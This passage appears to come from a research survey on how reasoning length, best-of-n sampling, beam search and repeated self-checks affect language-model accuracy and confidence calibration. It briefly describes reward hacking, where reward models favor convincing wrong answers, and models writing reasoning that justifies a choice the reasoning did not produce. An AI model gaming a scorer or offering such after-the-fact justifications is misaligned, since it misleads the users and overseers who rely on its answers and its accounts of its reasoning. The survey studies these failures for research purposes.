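| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 10.9 | 26.2 |
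| Without exploring alternatives and backtracking | 16.1 | 34.1 |
| No chain | 15.0 | 35.9 |

Accuracy hardly changed between the original and edited chains, but without the alternatives and backtracking, the model was about as badly calibrated as it was with no chain. A chain that contains only arguments for the final answer apparently doesn't improve calibration, even if each step looks sound.

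This shows that the model's stated confidence depends partly on the doubts in its chain. It is weaker evidence that the doubts were well founded, since removing all the objections from an account is likely to make any reader overconfident. The general improvement in calibration suggests that the doubts were informative on average. Chat models benefited too. With three examples of this style of thinking, GLM-4-32B's gap fell from 15 points to 3 on TriviaQA and from 34 to 13 on NonambigQA.

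The two factual sets also illustrate the problem of a changing mix. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's gap was 4 points on TriviaQA but nearly 20 on NonambigQA, where it answered only 49% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence was rarely below 55%, so it could not fall much when a set of questions was hard.

Results are less encouraging with other measures of confidence. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measures confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, and finds that the average gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 19 to 31 points over eight reasoning steps. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), a vision-language model's confidence did not consistently fall after it expressed doubt partway through a chain. In one case the model hesitated six times, answered wrongly and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10. Stated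 confidence in a text-only reasoning model may be better calibrated than either of these, but a developer cannot assume that one kind of score is calibrated because another is.

Another limitation is that Yoon and colleagues mainly compare two types of model, rather than short and long searches by one model, which is the comparison that matters here. When they forced reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve. They suggest that the quality of the thinking matters more than the quantity.

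These results also don't establish the proof's premise, because Yoon and colleagues measured calibration at fixed points along the chain, whereas the proof requires confidence to be right given everything that came before. Suppose a model's answers are right half of the time, and its confidence at any check is either 90% or 37%. A right answer gets 90% on 45% of checks and a wrong answer on 5%, independently each time. Each check is perfectly calibrated on its own, because nine in ten of the answers that get 90% are right. But if the model checks up to ten times and accepts the answer at the first 90%, it accepts nearly all right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so only 71% of the accepted answers are right. To satisfy the premise, the model's confidence would have to take earlier checks into account. After nine checks at 37%, a tenth that would give 90% on its own should leave the model only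 6% confident.

### Deduction and recall

Whether thinking can supply new grounds for an answer depends on the question. The problem about Allen's age contains everything needed to solve it, and the model can check its working by confirming that ages of 63 and 99 are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. Checking by a different route like this can justify more confidence.

Reasoning has less to work with when a question depends on recall. If training left no trace of the year someone received a fellowship, the model can't work it out from the question. Zhao and colleagues' proof that thinking adds no information to what the model already contains applies fully here. When the model has relevant memories, thinking can still bring them together, as it did when a model connected the Council of 500 to Cleisthenes.

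Longer reasoning may also help a model judge how likely its answer is to be right. Yoon and colleagues chose TriviaQA and NonambigQA because a chain of thought does little to improve accuracy on them, but the reasoning models still became better calibrated as their chains grew. When a model tries and fails to recall supporting details, that is a sign that its current answer may be a guess. Longer thinking about a fact can therefore be useful even when it should end in lower confidence or "I don't know".

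That requires the model to distinguish what it remembers from what it has made up, such as the sources cited in the chain about Mylopoulos. If it counts what it made up as evidence, its confidence is no longer the probability of being right given the record, and the guarantee does not apply.

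## The view that models confirm their first answer

A model can overrate an answer without making anything up, if most of its reasoning supports that answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) uses the example of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but a model may settle on walking and then explain that short trips are better on foot. The paper calls this "advocacy", meaning reasoning in which each step sounds sensible but the model didn't derive its conclusion from the steps.

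On this view, reasoning models settle on an answer early and spend much of the remaining chain of thought supporting it. They become more confident as they add arguments, although they have hardly looked for alternatives. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) points out that a model's prior belief can affect both the reasoning it writes and the answer it draws from that reasoning.

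The matching mistake in statistics is to test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. Suppose an analyst notices in a hospital's records that patients born in March recovered fastest, then uses the same records to test whether people born in March recover faster than others. If birth month makes no difference, and each of the twelve months has an independent 5% chance of passing the test, the best-looking month will pass 46% of the time. Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't help, because the analyst ran only one. The analyst would need to test the hypothesis on other patients.

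Similarly, if a model draws an answer from information it recalls and then checks the answer against the same information, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Counting candidate answers would not correct for this, since the chain of reasoning may contain only one.

### How often reflection changes an answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often models change an answer after reaching one. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. To find candidate answers, they gave another model, gpt-oss-120b, each problem and its chain with numbered lines. It listed every line that stated an answer or left only a trivial step, such as taking a remainder, without judging whether the answer was right. A separate program then compared each candidate with the correct answer. Four people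 checked 426 of the candidates and accepted 94%.

The researchers call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases under 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

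The 90% figure partly reflects how Kang and colleagues counted reflections. Their extraction prompt asked for every restatement of an answer, so if a model works out an answer, repeats it on the next line and then puts it in a box, the two repeats count as reflections that change nothing. The small gain in accuracy does not depend on how reflections were counted.

Training did not easily make reflection more useful. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning chains from Qwen3-8B, varying the share of chains in which a reflection corrected a mistake from 0% to 100%. Whatever the share, after a wrong candidate answer, the models' next candidate was right only about 4% to 6% of the time.

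Much of this text also seems unnecessary for reaching the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that models typically give the word "wait" a low probability when the reflection only affirms earlier steps. Blocking the word whenever its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8% to 19%, with little or no loss of accuracy.

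### Whether the confirmed answers were right

Between 62% and 89% of first answers in the mathematics tests were right, depending on the model. A good check should leave a right answer unchanged, so the 90% figure alone is not evidence of bias. How often the models corrected wrong first answers matters more. The table shows this for two models, with the hardest problems first. The last column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong, so it also subtracts cases in which a model abandoned a right answer.

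| Model | Problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers corrected (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2025 | 33.1% | 34.3% | 2% |
| | Olympiad Bench | 60.7% | 67.4% | 17% |
| | MATH500 | 84.4% | 89.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| | Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| | MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |

On MATH500, Qwen3-8B corrected two thirds of its wrong first answers, which suggests real checking. Some of these corrections may be extraction errors, because only 8% of its first answers there were wrong and about 6% of extractions were faulty. On AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Llama-8B got two thirds of its first answers wrong and corrected almost none of them.

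This is not necessarily bias toward the first answer, since a model that cannot solve a problem has no right answer to switch to. In that case, its confidence should fall as its checks prove inconclusive, but Kang and colleagues did not measure confidence.

Their candidate counts do show why a correction based on the number of candidates would work badly. Magistral-Small, another of the eight models, averaged 9.3 candidates per chain on MATH500 and 4.0 on AIME 2025, yet 97% of its final answers were right on MATH500, compared with 73% on AIME 2025. The correction would have penalized the easy problems most, largely because the model repeated right answers on them.

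### When a model settles on its answer

The first answer in these chains came on average after more than half of the tokens, so it was not a snap guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had three models answer AIME 2024 problems without reasoning. The models' most frequent guesses were right on 0% to 3% of the problems, compared with 63% to 77% after reasoning. The chains were 24% to 43% longer on the half of the problems where these guesses were further from the reasoned answer, so the models did not simply defend them. A conflict with the first impression seems to lead to more reflection, so if models do stop searching early in mathematics, it must be after a good deal of work.

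Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for that point by cutting chains after every sentence and making the model answer. The model's confidence usually jumped to its final level in a single sentence, the "commitment boundary", and barely changed afterward. The boundary came on average after 13% to 23% of the chain for Google's Gemma 4, depending on the problems, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The models often rechecked the answer after the boundary, but to little effect. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's chains, the model still gave the same answer in 95% of runs. When they altered a fifth of those before the boundary, this fell to 61%. Text that leaves the answer unchanged can still improve calibration, though, as the alternatives and backtracking did in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

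Before the boundary, the models often did search. In many chains, a model was fairly confident in an intermediate guess and later abandoned it, as the evidence-gathering view predicts. Scalena and colleagues also kept only chains that had raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 50 percentage points, so their results provide little evidence about whether models stick with wrong answers.

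In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) took the multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, had answered wrongly and measured its preferences at five points along each reasoning chain. In 34% of these errors, the wrong option led by the midpoint and stayed ahead. In the rest, the model settled on its wrong answer later, so early commitment by this definition explains only a minority of its mistakes.

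Experiments on a model's decision whether to use a tool give a more direct sign of advocacy. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted this decision from the model's internal activity, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering the activity to push the decision the other way reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model's written reasoning often justified the new decision. Models can therefore justify a choice with reasons that did not produce it, although the experiment does not show how often they do so without interference.

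Models can also keep a belief when new information contradicts it. *DERELAB* (2026) found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, although the effect was negligible in at least one of these.

### Confidence that comes from repetition

*The Cost of Reasoning*, the study of vision-language models in which confidence grew about equally for right and wrong answers, proposes a mechanism it calls implicit answer conditioning. A token's probability measures how predictable it is from all the text before it. In one example, the model reasoned toward a length of 3 inches when the correct answer was 2. By the end, "3" was easy to predict because the reasoning already implied it, and the model's confidence was higher than without reasoning.

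The study argues that chain length is not the cause. Longer chains were associated with lower confidence after accounting for whether answers were right. Confidence was higher when the chain mentioned the final answer more often, even among wrong answers. The length comparison is only suggestive because harder questions tend to produce longer chains, and it does not show how confidence would change if the same chain continued.

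An experiment on 3,900 reasoning chains about images from Qwen3-VL-8B gives stronger evidence. The researchers hid every mention of the final answer and recalculated the answer's probability. They scored how well this probability separated right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Hiding the answer raised it to 0.48, while hiding the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. On visual mathematics problems, the score was 0.52 without reasoning and 0.12 with it, and hiding the answer raised it only to 0.20.

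In another test, the model answered 200 of the mathematics problems several times in one conversation, with all its earlier reasoning and answers in view. After one round, the probability it assigned to its answer rose to nearly 100%, without a matching gain in accuracy.

These results concern token probabilities. When the researchers instead asked the models whether they were confident, or measured agreement among ten separately drawn answers, reasoning did not systematically inflate confidence. With reasoning, agreement among the answers often became a better guide to which were right. The model writes each chain separately, so committing to an answer in one chain cannot affect the others.

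### The commitment model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn early commitment into a simple mathematical model. It has three steps:

1. The language model draws an initial hypothesis, h₀, in response to the question.
2. It writes its chain one token at a time, each depending on the question, h₀ and the tokens so far.
3. It gives an answer and a confidence level based on all of this text.

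They assume that text supporting h₀ becomes more likely as the chain grows, and that confidence rises with the share of such text. Whether the answer is right depends only on h₀. If h₀ is wrong with probability ε, and c(B) is the average confidence after a chain of B tokens, then

confidence minus accuracy = c(B) − (1 − ε).

Only the confidence c(B) changes with the length of the chain. If the error rate ε is 40% and confidence rises from 65% to 95%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 to 35 percentage points, even though the model has considered only one candidate. In the multiple-testing calculation, by contrast, the false-acceptance rate is fixed and the number of candidates grows.

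The data are too weak to support the commitment model. Hiremath and Hiremath used 47 trick questions and could score only 42% of the responses. They tested one language model, Llama-3.1-8B, with several amounts of reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most, and its overconfidence fell from 49 points to 25, the opposite of what the commitment model predicts. Overconfidence did grow between brief and medium reasoning, from 25 to 34 points, but with so few questions this could be chance.

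The paper's main result is that calibration was worst after brief reasoning, but the figures behind it cannot all be correct. The paper reports a calibration error of about 4 points without reasoning. Calibration error averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy within each band of confidence, so it cannot be smaller than the overall gap, which is 49 points.

### How to tell confirmation from multiple testing

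If models confirm their first answer, their chains should contain few distinct candidates, wrong final answers should appear early, and confidence should rise as the model repeats an answer. The multiple-testing view predicts none of this. It requires many distinct candidates and implies that answers found late in the search are the most likely to be wrong.

The evidence so far is mixed. Models often repeat themselves, and even separate chains tend to contain the same guesses. Scalena and colleagues found that two of gpt-oss-20b's chains for the same problem typically shared 71% of their intermediate guesses. But only a third of the errors that Pan and colleagues studied were settled by the midpoint. Some chains fit both views. In the search for Mylopoulos's fellowship, gpt-oss-20b tried several years, as in multiple testing, and then kept returning to 2005.

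An experiment could separate the two views by taking chains in which the first candidate is wrong and measuring the model's confidence in that candidate at regular intervals from its first appearance, even if the model later prefers another answer. If the model is confirming its first answer, average confidence in these candidates should rise. If the problem is multiple testing, the average should stay about level, and errors should come from new candidates or from brief jumps above the threshold. If the model is gathering evidence, the average should fall.

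The experimenter must use the average confidence at each point, not the highest so far, because the highest so far can never fall. The experimenter must also track the first candidate answer in the chain, not the final one, because confidence in the final answer tends to rise along the chain anyway. If average confidence did rise, the experimenter could repeat the measurements with all earlier mentions of the candidate hidden to see how much of the increase came from repetition.

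## Whether the highest-scoring answer is still the right one as samples grow

In best-of-n sampling, a wrong answer is selected only if it outscores every right answer in the sample, whereas in a search that stops at the first accepted answer, it only has to pass a threshold. Drawing more samples gives both right and wrong answers more chances at an exceptionally high score, so accuracy could rise or fall, although the winning score almost always rises.

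### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers, and a scorer rates each one with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The scores are accurate on average, but the highest of the 16 is about 1.77 too high, because it is the one that noise raised the most. This is called the *winner's curse*. The error grows slowly with the number of samples, from 1.03 for four answers to 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000.

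If the answers differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average amount by which the winning score exceeds the winner's true quality as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, κ is the average maximum of n standard normal draws (1.77 for 16), and h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, then σ is 1.41 and h² is one half. The best of 16 answers scores 2.5 above the average, and half of that lead is real. It therefore makes sense to pick the top answer but not to believe its score. Noise that all the answers share adds nothing to the curse, since it favors none of them.

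If the scores are probabilities of being right and are calibrated on each question separately, the score of the highest-scoring answer can be trusted. The samples are independent, so the other samples' scores carry no information about whether that answer is right.

Even a scorer that is calibrated across a whole set of questions can be overconfident about the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly. The scorer gives a 90% chance of being right to nine in ten of the right answers and one in ten of the wrong ones, and a 10% chance to the rest. It is perfectly calibrated on single answers. But if the model draws 16 answers per question, 81% of the questions it always gets wrong will have at least one answer scored at 90%. As a result, only 55% of the top answers with that score are right. Going from one sample to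 16 raises average confidence from 50% to 83% while accuracy stays at 50%, so the added confidence is unsupported.

### Ten thousand answers to each problem

In an early large experiment, the accuracy of the chosen answers stopped improving long before the share of problems with at least one right answer did. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples and for 98.4% with 10,000.

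The researchers chose among the answers by majority vote, by the highest score from a *reward model* (a model trained to rate answers), and by a vote weighted by those scores. When the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, the largest gain from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote cannot benefit from a right answer that appears once in a thousand samples. A reward model could, but this one did not reliably pick out such answers.

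Accuracy can also fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that best-of-n selection with an imperfect reward model made true performance worse beyond a certain number of samples, according to *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this *reward over-optimization* or reward hacking.

### How right and wrong answers compete for the top score

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada explain both outcomes in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. If a model is right with probability p, then n samples contain about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Picking the top-scoring answer succeeds if a right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

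Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With very many samples, accuracy depends only on the upper tails of the two score distributions, meaning how often right and wrong answers get extremely high scores. Combining these early and late effects gives four typical patterns in how accuracy changes as samples grow.

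| | Right answers dominate the upper tail | Wrong answers dominate the upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers usually score higher** | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| **Wrong answers usually score higher** | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy keeps falling |

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the set with the larger spread dominates the upper tail, even if its mean is lower. Let μc and σc be the mean and standard deviation of the scores of right (correct) answers, and μw and σw those of wrong answers. Accuracy rises and then falls when

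μc > μw and σw > σc.

The highest of n normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so a larger σ eventually makes up for a lower μ. Setting the two maxima equal gives the number of samples at which the wrong answers catch up:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)²).

With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 7 if the spreads differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. A small error in measuring the spreads can therefore make the estimate of n* useless.

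Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough scale, not the exact best number of samples. The formula also leaves out p, the share of answers that are right, although wrong answers catch up in score after fewer samples when right ones are rare. The formula works fairly well in an example where half of the answers are right, right answers' scores have a mean and standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. In that case n* is about 7.

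| Samples | Chance that the top answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 16 | 61% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 21% |

Accuracy peaks at about five samples. By 100 samples, picking an answer at random would work better than picking the one with the highest score.

### What real scores look like

Yano and colleagues tested whether real scores behave this way by running six reward models on the answers that Brown and colleagues had published, covering 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71%, wrong answers also had the larger spread, which is the condition for a rise followed by a decline.

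Overall accuracy still mostly rose up to 8,192 samples. With a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. But on the problems that the paper classes as reward hacking, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

The overall rise may be partly because the turning point lies beyond the largest sample tested. Putting the average means and variances that the paper reports for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH into the formula gives an n* of about 4 for one reward model, RAMO, and about 25,000 for another, Skywork. These figures are rough because the averages combine many problems, but they show how much the turning point depends on the reward model.

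The larger spread of wrong answers' scores can also be misleading, because it may come from very low scores, which are never the highest. In ten of the twelve combinations of reward model and problem set that used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail at the bottom than at the top. A normal distribution fitted to such scores overstates the chance that a wrong answer will score highest.

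Yano and colleagues also tested a rule for stopping early that doesn't need an answer key. It fits two normal distributions to the scores of a question's sampled answers, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the right answers, and stops when the number of samples reaches the estimated n*. With a limit of 8,192 samples, the rule reduced computation by 21% to 32% across four reward models and changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. So far, it looks more useful for saving computation than for preventing errors.

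### A limit for beam search

*Beam search* makes the same kind of selection among partial solutions, dropping the lower-scoring ones at each step. In Dalal and colleagues' version, a search of width k continues each of k partial solutions in k ways, scores the k² results and keeps the k highest-scoring ones.

Their theory considers n candidates for a step, of which one is right and better than the others by an amount Δ. The scorer adds normal noise with the same standard deviation σ to every candidate. The right candidate gets a single draw of noise, but the best-scoring wrong one has the luckiest of n − 1 draws. Its score is therefore too high by about

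σ√(2 log(n − 1)).

When this bias exceeds Δ, the best wrong candidate outscores the right one on average. Solving for n gives a limit on the number of candidates:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

The limit is below three candidates if Δ equals σ, about eight if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search. The formula overestimates the bias when n is small. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives a bias of 2.33σ, but the true average is 1.74σ.

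Dalal and colleagues tested beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used two scorers. One was each model's own *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is under that model. The other was a model trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no search to a search of width 4.

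| Model | Scored by its own perplexity | Scored by a trained step scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The experiment gives good evidence that a search is only as useful as its scorer, but weaker evidence that searching with perplexity does harm. Each of the two losses is less than twice its standard error, so they could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't test the formula for n̂ directly, since nobody measured Δ and σ, which Dalal and colleagues regard as unobservable. They use the formula as a qualitative guide.

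They also examined 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly without search and wrongly with a search of width 4. The wrong solutions consistently scored higher than the right ones, a pattern they call reward inversion. But a search that picks high scores will usually find a higher score than a single sample, whether or not it improves the answer. Comparing these cases with the questions that the search corrected would be more informative.

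Their results also suggest that perplexity was often too coarse to separate the best candidates. In 44% of 2,770 selections on the biology questions, the top two differed in perplexity by less than 0.1.

### Why the two theories seem to disagree

When the noise is equal for right and wrong answers, Dalal and colleagues predict that search stops helping after n̂ candidates, while Yano and colleagues predict that accuracy approaches 100%. The predictions differ because the theories make different assumptions about the number of right answers. Dalal and colleagues assume there is only one right candidate, however many the search generates, so every added candidate is a wrong one that could outscore it. Yano and colleagues assume that right answers stay a fixed share of the sample, so a larger sample also gives right answers more chances at a high score.

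The table shows the chance that the highest-scoring answer is right when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and right answers are better than wrong ones by 2. These values give an n̂ of about eight.

| Candidates | One is right | Half are right, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 71% |
| 16 | 59% | 98% |
| 100 | 32% | over 99% |

Even when only one candidate is right, the score remains useful beyond n̂. With 16 candidates, a random pick would be right 6% of the time, while the top-scoring candidate is right 59% of the time. Accuracy falls in this column because right candidates make up a smaller share of the total, even though the scorer is as good as before.

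For separate samples from the same model, it is more realistic to assume that a fixed share of the answers are right. Assuming a single right candidate fits a problem so hard that the whole sample contains about one right answer. Dalal and colleagues describe this as the hardest case for beam search. They treat their limit as cautious, meaning that search should help below it and may still help above it.

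If wider search really did make Llama and Mistral less accurate in their experiment, the cause was probably not noise that affects right and wrong continuations equally, because a wider search also generates more right continuations. More likely, the steps with the very best perplexity were wrong unusually often, perhaps because they were fluent and conventional.

### A general condition for decline

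Neither theory's assumptions are necessary. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the ranking of answers to a single question. Let u be the share of the model's answers that a given answer outscores, so that u = 0.99 marks the edge of the top 1%, and let Q(u) be the chance that an answer at that rank is right. Then

accuracy with n samples = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ describes where the winner is likely to rank among the model's answers by score, and that rank moves toward the top as n grows. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% nearly half of the time. A scorer that ranks most answers well can therefore still make best-of-64 selection fail through mistakes in that top 1%.

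Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall as n grows only if Q(u) falls over some range, meaning that higher-scoring answers in that range are less likely to be right. Normal noise that is the same for good and bad answers never causes this, which agrees with Yano and colleagues. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, a very high score is more likely to be a fluke than a sign of quality, and accuracy eventually returns to that of a random pick. If the noise is normal but larger for bad answers than for good ones, accuracy can end up below that of a random pick.

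They found that such failures were rare in real data. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. Answers with scores in the top eighth were right less often than the average answer in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task. All six involved MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With three of these reward models, best-of-32 selection was 8 to 17 percentage points less accurate than a single sample. With a fourth, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and was 6 points lower by 32.

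Picking the right answer may be hard in programming because a program can look clean and still fail. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) argues that a language model judging an answer without a reference solution rates how plausible the answer looks. In Zhou's experiments, best-of-n selection favored convincing wrong answers in both programming and competition mathematics.

Gui and colleagues also collected 256 answers per problem on two sets of mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer did not clearly decline with more samples for any of them. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answers, accuracy on one set peaked at four samples and was 6 points lower by 256. Accuracy did not clearly decline when the question was hidden but the usual chat format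 was kept, so the change in format may have caused part of the drop.

These results are compatible with the finding that 71% of cases met the condition for an eventual decline. That condition applies to unlimited samples and assumes normal distributions, whereas Gui and colleagues measured results within 32 or 256 samples. They prove that no finite set of answers can rule out a decline at larger sample sizes.

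### How to check a particular model and scorer

The deciding measurement is Q(u) near the top, for the model, scorer and kind of question a developer plans to use. The developer needs questions with known answers and, for each one, at least as many samples as the system will draw in use. The developer then ranks the answers to each question by score and checks whether the share of right answers keeps rising up to the highest ranks. To plan for best-of-64 selection, for example, a developer could draw 256 answers per question and look closely at the top four. The developer can also use the same data to calculate the accuracy for every smaller number of samples.

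To pick the best answer to a question, a scorer must rank the answers to that question correctly. A scorer that gives high scores to easy questions and low scores to hard ones can seem accurate on pooled data, even if it cannot tell two answers to the same question apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied a judge that chose among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Its choices gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

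Results from one task may not carry over to another. Iyengar examined a score that combines several judges and reward models. Picking the highest-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems but only about 43% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A single verdict from one language model did better on GPQA, at 46% to 49%.

Dalal and colleagues suggest a smaller test: comparing a search of width 2 with no search on a small set of questions. This can expose a useless scorer, but it would miss cases where results improve at first and then decline as the search widens. In the example with unequal spreads, two samples were better than one, but 1,000 were much worse.

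Gui and colleagues tested the full measurement by choosing a limit on the number of samples with half of the questions and applying it to the other half. Compared with always using 32 samples, the limit raised accuracy by 9 points in the six combinations with bad top ranks and by just under 1 point across all 65 combinations. A simpler measure, how often a scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one, predicted about equally well where a limit would help.

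Q(u) depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the winner's confidence is justified. To check that, a developer can compare confidence with accuracy among the winners alone, as *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does. In the example where the scorer was perfectly calibrated on single answers, this comparison would show that winners with 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time. The developer would have to repeat the comparison for each number of samples, because the overconfidence grows with n.

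## Whether a model's repeated checks of its own answer count as new evidence

A developer can have the model check each candidate answer several times and accept it only if it passes every time. This makes the acceptance rule stricter, which a long search needs under the multiple-testing view. How much stricter it becomes depends on how likely a wrong answer that has passed one check is to pass the next.

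### What independent checks would be worth

Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by τ/α, the check's true-acceptance rate divided by its false-acceptance rate. If the checks err independently, passing k of them multiplies the odds by

(τ/α)ᵏ.

In *Odds Law* (2026), Aksu proves that if repeated checks are independent, each tenfold cut in the chance of error takes about the same number of extra checks. For example, if a check accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones, each pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 3.3, so two more passes cut the chance of error about tenfold. An answer that starts at even odds is 77% likely to be right after one pass and 99.9994% likely after ten.

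Independent checks would greatly reduce the risk that a long search ends in a wrong answer. In the earlier example, where half of the questions were unanswerable, 42% of the answers given were wrong after up to twenty tries. Requiring each candidate to pass two independent checks would lower the chance of accepting a wrong candidate from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of accepting a correct one from 90% to 81%. The share of given answers that were wrong would then fall to 5%.

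### Why later checks add less

Checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent, because they share its blind spots. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability α of passing a check. For example, α might be 0.1 for an obvious error and 0.9 for a subtle one. The model treats checks of any given answer as independent, and its basic version assumes that right answers always pass.

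Let p be the probability that a candidate is right before any checks, and let mₖ be the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers, which is the chance that a wrong answer passes k checks. Then

reliability after k checks = p / (p + (1 − p)mₖ).

If every wrong answer had the same α, this would agree with the formula for independent checks. When α varies, the wrong answers that pass the early checks are mostly those the checker is more likely to accept. Suppose half of the wrong answers pass a check 10% of the time and the other half pass 50% of the time. The first check accepts 30% of the wrong answers, but five in six of those come from the group with the 50% pass rate, so the second check accepts 43% of the wrong answers that passed the first.

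Han measures the overlap between checks as the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. The correlation is 0 if all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, and 1 if each wrong answer either always passes or never does. The table shows Han's worked example, in which half the candidate answers are correct, a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation is 0.3. The last column follows from Han's formulas.

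| Checks passed | Reliability if checks were independent | Reliability in Han's model | Remaining errors that the latest check rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 70% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 49% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 26% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 14% |

A developer who assumed the checks were independent would expect about six wrong answers per million accepted after ten checks. Han's model gives about 18,000 per million, 3,000 times as many. Cutting that error tenfold would take about 35 more checks, rather than the two expected under independence. The first row is the same in both columns because correlation reduces the value of only the later checks.

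Repeated checks can even make accepted answers less reliable, because real checkers also reject right answers. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but both rates vary from answer to answer. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. By then hardly any right answers have passed every check, while the most persuasive wrong ones still pass.

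### Errors that always pass

Some wrong answers may pass however often the model checks them. Take 100 candidates, of which 50 are right, and suppose that 20% of the wrong ones always pass. Repeated checks can remove at most 40 of the 50 wrong answers. That leaves 50 right and 10 wrong, so reliability cannot exceed 50/60, or 83%. If s is the share of wrong answers that always pass, then mₖ can never fall below s, and

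highest possible reliability = p / (p + (1 − p)s).

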